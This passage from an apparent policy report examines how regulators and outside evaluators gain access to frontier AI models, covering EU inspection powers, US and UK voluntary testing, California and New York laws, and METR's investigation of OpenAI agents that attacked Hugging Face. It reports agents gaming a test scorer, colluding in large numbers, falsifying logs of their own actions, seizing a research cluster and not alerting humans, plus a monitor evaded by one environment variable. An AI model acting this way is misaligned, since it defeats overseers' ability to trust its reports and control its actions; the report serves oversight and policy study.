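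A technical arrangement can reduce the conflict. MINT Research reports on a pilot in which AVERI, an institute that develops AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without revealing its prompts to Google or seeing Google's own assets. The pilot used hardware that makes it possible to verify which software is running. Some things remained unverified, and everyone still had to trust Google at certain points. The Commission could require a similar arrangement in an access decision, because it may specify the technical means.

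### Who decides what counts as safe

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, accepts that access is necessary but argues that it leaves an important gap, because the Commission could inspect a model thoroughly and still be judging it by the vendor's own standard. Most vendors aim to comply with the act by following the code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the code, vendors are asked to justify their limits for acceptable risk, but they choose those limits and much of the method for testing against them.

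One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the model sometimes refuses a task, and the refusal doesn't show whether it could have done it. OpenAI counts refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 such tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70 per cent under OpenAI's rule, 40 per cent if refusals count as failures, and 57 per cent if they are left out. OpenAI's rule is the most cautious of the three, and OpenAI disclosed it. But a vendor that counted refusals as failures could report the same model as well under its own danger limit.

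Access would help a good deal in this case. With the weights, or permission to fine-tune, the Commission could train a version of the model that doesn't refuse and count how many of the 30 tasks it completes. Article 92 also lets the Commission design its own tests instead of repeating the vendor's.

Access helps much less with Martino Lena's second example. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. An inspector could measure how much monitoring had deteriorated, but not determine how much deterioration is acceptable. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which vendors make such judgments, and require each vendor to record what it decided and why. The office could then compare vendors and challenge the outliers. This would show where the office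 lacks a measurable standard like the American exhaust limits, though it wouldn't provide one.

### Source code in trade agreements

The AI Act lets the Commission demand source code, but several trade agreements contain clauses that restrict such demands. Countries introduced these clauses to stop governments from making foreign companies hand over their software as a condition of entering a market. Most of the clauses include exceptions for regulators, some broader than others.

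The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has the best-known clause, which bans demands for source code, or for algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of importing or selling software. A regulator may still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection if it guards against unauthorized disclosure. The EU isn't a party to the agreement, so it doesn't need this exception, though an inspection under Article 92 would fairly clearly qualify.

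The EU's own agreements matter more:

- The agreement with Japan, in force since 2019, bans demands for source code in general. Its specific exceptions cover matters such as competition law and intellectual property, so an AI inspection would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.
- The 2020 agreement with Britain has an exception for regulators that protect the public safety of users online, with safeguards against disclosure. A test for dangerous abilities might qualify.
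- The agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, lets regulators see source code to check compliance with their laws, and expressly mentions laws against discrimination and bias.

These clauses protect only software that belongs to a person or company from the other country, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't rely on them. Google might invoke the British clause, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it would have to show that a British company owns the code. Companies also generally can't enforce these agreements themselves and would need their government to take up the dispute.

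The clauses probably don't cover weights either. Weights come from training rather than from programmers, and Regulation 2026/1755 lists them separately from source code. A language model's code reveals little about how it behaves, so the Commission could do most evaluations almost as well without it. The clauses would matter more if future agreements extended them to weights.

### Using what an inspection yields

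On paper, the regulation closes the audit gap that Seth and Sankarapu found, at least for one regulator and the models on its market. Interpretability is still limited, and a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would go to court to contest any claim that its model's activations prove an intent to deceive.

But much of what the Commission can demand doesn't require interpretation in that sense. It can run thousands of queries that the vendor can't see, check that it is testing the right model, and compare the vendor's internal test results with the published ones. It can search training records for a penalty like the one that taught Google's model to stop mentioning shortcuts. Forty competent people could do a good part of this now. Researchers are less able to use the power to inspect and modify activations, but the regulation names no particular method, so the Commission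 can adopt better tools without asking legislators for new powers.

The law also requires the vendor to assess systemic risks. If a vendor can't show that its tests were adequate, the Commission can treat that as the breach, without having to prove from the weights that the model is dangerous. American credit law similarly gives a lender no exemption because its model is opaque. However, inspectors may end up checking only whether the vendor documented its search for dangers, which is roughly what happened with the conflict minerals reports. The Commission can avoid this by testing some models itself, but it has not yet ordered access to one.

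## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

American and British officials have tested many closed models, some before release, because the vendors agreed to it. Unlike the European Commission, they have no general power to make a vendor open its model.

### What American testers receive

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since August 2024, which it later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then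 completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Vendors often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have weaker safeguards or none. Testers can then find out whether a model can do the dangerous tasks its public version refuses.

Ordinary customers don't get such a version, but testers who send it tasks and read the answers still have only black-box access. NIST mentions no access to weights or activations. The agreements cover joint research and testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

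In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attack that combined the flaws with another technique worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

### The executive order of June 2026

Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the voluntary regime with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which compelled developers of the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. He planned to sign his own order on May 21, 2026, but held off over concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness. Some of those involved wanted mandatory testing. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules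 for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, secured a voluntary system and a shorter testing period.

Trump signed the order on June 2. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
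2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

A full 30 days contains 20 to 22 business days, which would meet the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as adequate. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum and doesn't specify what "access" means, so an agency might receive a copy of the model or only an account for querying it.

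The order also bars using these provisions to create a mandatory license. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a developer that does not take part faces no penalty, and the order gives no one authority to delay the release of its models. OpenAI announced within days that it would comply, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. The agencies finished writing the terms two months after that announcement.

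### A framework that few people have read

The administration had finalized the framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most public details come from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release.

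A September Axios article, also titled *Scoop* (2026), reported that even the companies that were briefed were essentially relying on memory afterward. It added that the framework has no process for publicly reporting harm that advanced models cause before their release. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry in the industry that companies that weren't briefed might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. The White House still hadn't published the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

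Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let vendors train their models to pass. The reason for keeping the confidentiality rules or the length of a review secret is less clear.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) especially criticizes the NSA's role. The agency's director has authority over both the threshold and the decision whether a model crosses it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, assess the models. The agencies would still make the final decision. These centers would be clearly independent of the vendors but less independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department,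 which includes the NSA.

### How voluntary is it?

The US government has other ways to press a company that refuses. It is a major customer for many of these systems, as Fenwick points out, and it can restrict exports. GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model* reports that Anthropic withdrew its latest Mythos and Fable models after the government imposed export restrictions over cybersecurity concerns, and that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

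After those episodes, a vendor might prefer a 30-day review to the risk of a sudden ban. Officials can't use the order to block a release, but a test result could give them a reason to use another power that can. The threat of a ban makes vendors more likely to cooperate than the order's wording suggests, but it could also discourage them from handing over more than they have to.

### The White House Accord

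On September 29, 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

The signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's (2026) summary of the text in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and specifies that the audits are both internal and external. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. The external audits matter most for access, because an outside auditor has to see something that the public can't. They fall to private evaluators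 rather than government testers.

Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. A company that skipped its audit would break its promise but not the law. It could get into legal trouble if it falsely told customers or investors that an audit had taken place, since ordinary rules against deception would apply. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

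Ten days later, on October 9, the administration took a firmer line on security incidents. Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must report incidents with their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic had reported several incidents involving government systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In one, a model under test submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's 120-day deadline falls in early 2027. A task force can't create a fine without a statute, so it is uncertain what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident.

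### Britain's institute and the September request

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but it has no statutory right of access to models. The government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but the institute still needs vendors' permission, so its access varies. Vendors have let it test models before release, but Charnock and colleagues found that it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

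A third party could interrupt this arrangement. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) combines the two accounts and traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

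The sequence fits the June order, under which the government's 30-day period comes before any release to trusted partners. It had been unclear since August whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. The company said the model was available only to certain American organizations and that it was working with the government to widen access. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

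The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had then reversed the request, so American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account of the story, adds that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded. The reversal rests on a single newspaper's reporting, whereas an official confirmed the original request. It also only allows vendors to grant access and does not require them to.

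A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU does. Such a law might not have helped in September, because it would give Britain little power over a model that its vendor offers only to American organizations. If the US government used export controls instead of a request, a vendor would have to disobey one of the two governments.

### What California and New York require

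Two American states have written binding rules for the largest developers. Most of the duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets but must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

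The company must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The summaries cover the unreleased models that may fall outside the EU's AI Act, but they rely only on the company's own description.

SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
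- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without supervision. A model that submits visa applications during a test injures nobody, so the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes. Even the theft of a model's weights isn't reportable under the first item until someone is hurt.

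New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally differed more from SB 53, but the governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The main differences now concern reporting and enforcement:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
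| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law gives officials a right to inspect a model. A state attorney general who sued a developer could seek evidence from it, as in any lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

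SB 53 can still make a voluntary promise enforceable. If OpenAI wrote the accord's external audits into its published framework, California could fine the company for not carrying them out. But a $1 million fine would have little effect on a company of that size, and OpenAI writes the framework, so it could leave the promise out.

### Federal proposals

The strongest proposal in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and forbid companies to deploy an advanced model without taking part. The department could demand the code, training data and weights, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. This would give American officials a power comparable to the Commission's, with clearer authority to demand training data. The bill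 has not become law, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of a Great American AI Act on June 4, two days after Trump signed his order. They asked for comments before introducing it, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Companies could comply using their own records, without waiting for better interpretability tools.

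### What consent buys and what it costs

CAISI had finished its 40 voluntary evaluations before the Commission's powers of compulsory inspection began. Vendors have handed over unrestricted models without a legal dispute over what was proportionate. A company that expects useful bug reports has a reason to show testers where to look, while one facing a fine might disclose only the minimum.

Cooperation is especially valuable on classified matters. A classified test can draw on information about cyberattacks that the NSA will not share with a vendor, as well as the vendor's knowledge of its model, which the NSA lacks.

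These advantages depend on everyone involved continuing to agree. The British institute lost early access to at least one model although it had done nothing wrong. A vendor under commercial pressure could likewise withdraw, and neither government could fine it for doing so.

Testers that need developers to invite them back may also hesitate to publish criticism. This is hard to prove, because security is often a legitimate reason not to publish. But in 2025 CAISI published a detailed and unflattering comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it could download those models without permission. The public has seen far less of what CAISI found in unreleased American models.

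The American review is also narrow. The order covers cyberattacks but not lending, so a model could pass every classified test and still treat loan applicants differently based on religion. A bank that rents the model might learn that the government had reviewed it, but would learn nothing more.

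## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21. It then let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior, although no law required it to. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

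Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of access in unusual detail, so readers can compare the team's conclusions with what it was able to see.

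### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and METR settled on seven questions on July 29:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed to their behavior.

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts the team read date from July 7 or later.

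The team spent six days at OpenAI's premises. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but it could ask for data and talk to staff, and it spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Its main evidence was the messages the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of their work, including the raw chain of thought that OpenAI hides from customers. This was grey-box access, without weights or activations. The team also couldn't prompt the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack.

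OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the report, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model.

### Three visits instead of one

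The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the nearly complete set of transcripts arrived only for the last two days:

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the team learned about the data |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 280 selected transcripts and, late on the last day, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | Too little to support confident conclusions |
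| August 5–6 | More time with the same data, and answers about how staff had selected it | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had | The agents in them wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages |

The team discovered the gap by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the team could find authors for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and collected a fuller set.

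With that set of transcripts, METR traced 93 of 100 new messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely author. If the transcripts had covered only 95 per cent of the messages, there would have been about a 4 per cent chance of a result at least this good. Other evaluators could use the same check to see whether a vendor has given them only the transcripts that suit it. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check couldn't detect activity missing from both.

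### OpenAI's models as readers

Many of the team's roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computation, which METR valued at about $400,000, for free and raised the team's usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. METR took no other payment.

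GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for reading the transcripts, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless label. Another listed differences between two datasets that did not exist. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that one researcher jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

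The team read selected passages itself but had to accept much of the analysis on trust. It noticed no deliberate lies by its AI readers but wasn't confident it would have caught any. A second reading by an unrelated model might have exposed some of the errors. An open-weight model could in principle have done this on OpenAI's own machines, without the transcripts leaving the company.

### What the access added

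The outside report adds a good deal to OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It is hard to say exactly what the public would have learned from OpenAI alone, because OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside team's work.

OpenAI's summary describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The outside team concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's summary also mentions this expectation, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how the scorer works.

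The evidence on the agents' motives is only suggestive. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the AI readers found an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The team had no time to check these labels carefully.

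The outside investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents. The investigators could at least confirm that the instructions told the agents to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

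The most useful finding for future investigators may be that in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, for example by making one command appear in place of another. All the cases the team found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Tampering is not among the four patterns of misbehavior in OpenAI's summary. The team also searched for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought and found none, so an investigator with only the action logs would have had the less reliable part of the record.

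### What it left unanswered

The investigation did not cover why the agents behaved this way, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR interviewed staff and eventually received most of the transcripts for one week.

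Without access to the research model, the team couldn't test an explanation by changing one condition. For example, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. An investigator with access to the model could give it the same tasks and an easy way to report that they were broken, then see whether it still attacked anyone. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the setup it uses for ChatGPT. METR had no mandate to check whether such safeguards work.

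The investigation excluded July 13 to July 19, when the agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after the agents had gained powers that might have let them edit it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents edited it, but couldn't examine the transcripts that might have shown whether they did.

The team also couldn't assess how OpenAI had handled the warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27, staff responding to an alert linked suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. These decisions were arguably as important as anything the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

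### Traces from May

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found more activity from before the period METR had examined. OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). 李, in *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*, gives the date as May 13 and the number of accounts as two. The agents used the accounts to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers, though there is no evidence that this gave them access.

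OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed an incident on May 13 and had privately informed Hugging Face. Its technical report does describe an agent using a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file. The researchers thought the probing went further than the report described. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI might have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the probing in May.

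*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate attack in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Researchers said OpenAI's agents had flooded it with 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys, while OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign. METR's agreement excluded attacks on other targets unless they served the attack on Hugging Face. METR's team therefore had no mandate to look for incidents that people outside OpenAI found, even though it had thousands of pages of the agents' private reasoning.

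### How independent was it?

Critics objected that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can edit it. OpenAI had also set the dates, supplied the evidence and paid for the models that read it, and could decline to invite the same people next time. METR acknowledges some of this pressure in a footnote. The team knew its report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced its judgment during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

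On the first page, METR responds to the objection about redactions by stating that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe the gap, METR could have used this statement to tell readers that something was missing, though not what. That would be better than an unmarked redaction, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important, and the statement can't cover anything the team never saw.

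The return visits are stronger evidence of good faith, although each extension was OpenAI's decision. OpenAI could have ended the work after two days, when the team had too little data to be confident. Instead, it helped show that its first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete, and then supplied more.

OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access to the research model, because it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident. This answers the suspicion that OpenAI kept outsiders away from a model its own staff could use. It doesn't fully explain why nobody could run supervised experiments, since OpenAI still had the weights. But the model had just escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, so OpenAI had good reason to be careful about restarting it.

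### The powers of air-accident investigators

People who want more independent investigations often point to aviation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents under powers that Congress gave it:

| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Invitation | Law |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | Whatever the board considers relevant to the cause |
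| Evidence | What OpenAI supplied on request | Wreckage, company records and subpoenaed testimony |
| Trade secrets | OpenAI could remove them | The board can publish them to protect safety, usually after hearing the company's objections |
| Time | Six days on site | Often a year or more in all |

The NTSB needs manufacturers' help, much as METR needed OpenAI's staff to explain the data. Boeing's engineers routinely take part in the investigation when one of its aircraft crashes, and the company can propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the final report. In June 2024, while investigating a panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because the company had shared details with journalists. In the OpenAI investigation, only OpenAI could have cut off the other side's access.

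The NTSB can't fine a manufacturer or ground its aircraft, and its safety recommendations aren't binding. American law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperating less risky for companies. OpenAI had no such protection for what METR published. A law that gave AI investigators the NTSB's powers without this protection might meet more resistance from developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators longer stays inside the companies, which would give investigators more time but no right to remain.

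Another advantage in aviation is that airliners must carry recorders built to survive a crash. OpenAI's transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the team had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to look up the date or received it from a website. The agents could also falsify parts of the record. Developers don't need any progress in interpretability to keep timestamped logs where their agents can't reach them, and a law could require such logs.

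## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let embedded evaluators work in their offices for weeks or months and look for problems before anything went wrong.

### A flaw outside the model

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. The employee found that changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on) made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, so Anthropic would have been much less likely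 to monitor that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

The flaw wasn't in the model, so an evaluator with a full copy of the weights on her own computer would have missed it. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* two months later, on May 19. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites that report for the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on its model. For example, it matters whether the monitors cover every agent and what staff do after an alert.

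Apollo Research has two more objections to testing only the finished model shortly before release. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before then, for instance by tampering with its successor. It may also recognize the test and change its behavior. The attack on Hugging Face fits the first objection, since an internal research model was behind most of it.

### The September pledges

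In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says every leading AI company should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not its competitors did.

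Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise on September 12. Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter also cites supportive statements by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate. They also include staff of METR and Transluce, who had an interest in the outcome because both organizations later signed agreements.

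### Six people at Anthropic, four organizations at OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to company statements quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

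OpenAI announced its scheme on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each of four organizations a different task:

- Apollo Research is checking whether models try to subvert the safeguards on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire is analyzing the inside of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.
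- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each evaluator. The table draws on passages from OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on the evaluators' own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

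| | METR at Anthropic | The four organizations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and models | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, transcripts or monitoring records, depending on the task |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
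| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Payment | None for METR's first assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, which can include the evidence for a conclusion |
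| Right to publish | METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Raising an alarm | METR can publish its own assessments of incidents | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, then to a board committee |

As written, Anthropic's terms are broader, but OpenAI's give some evaluators more specific rights over models, including one that METR lacked in August. METR can now run checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and decide for itself what to look for within the chosen run.

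Only Goodfire's work clearly extends to activations, a notable change from January 2026, when no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. But Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and what it will publish is less definite than Apollo Research's two planned reports. Transluce has the raw chain of thought and many transcripts, which amounts to grey-box access. METR's first assessment at Anthropic relied on records and interviews. METR may be able to go further with the tools it has now, but employee-like access doesn't necessarily include the activations, since a risk assessor may never need them.

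Transluce's agreement has the most serious restriction on publication. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public report can cover only released models. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report. The board's Safety and Security Committee would, because it gets the full text. That is a useful safeguard if the committee acts on what it reads, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

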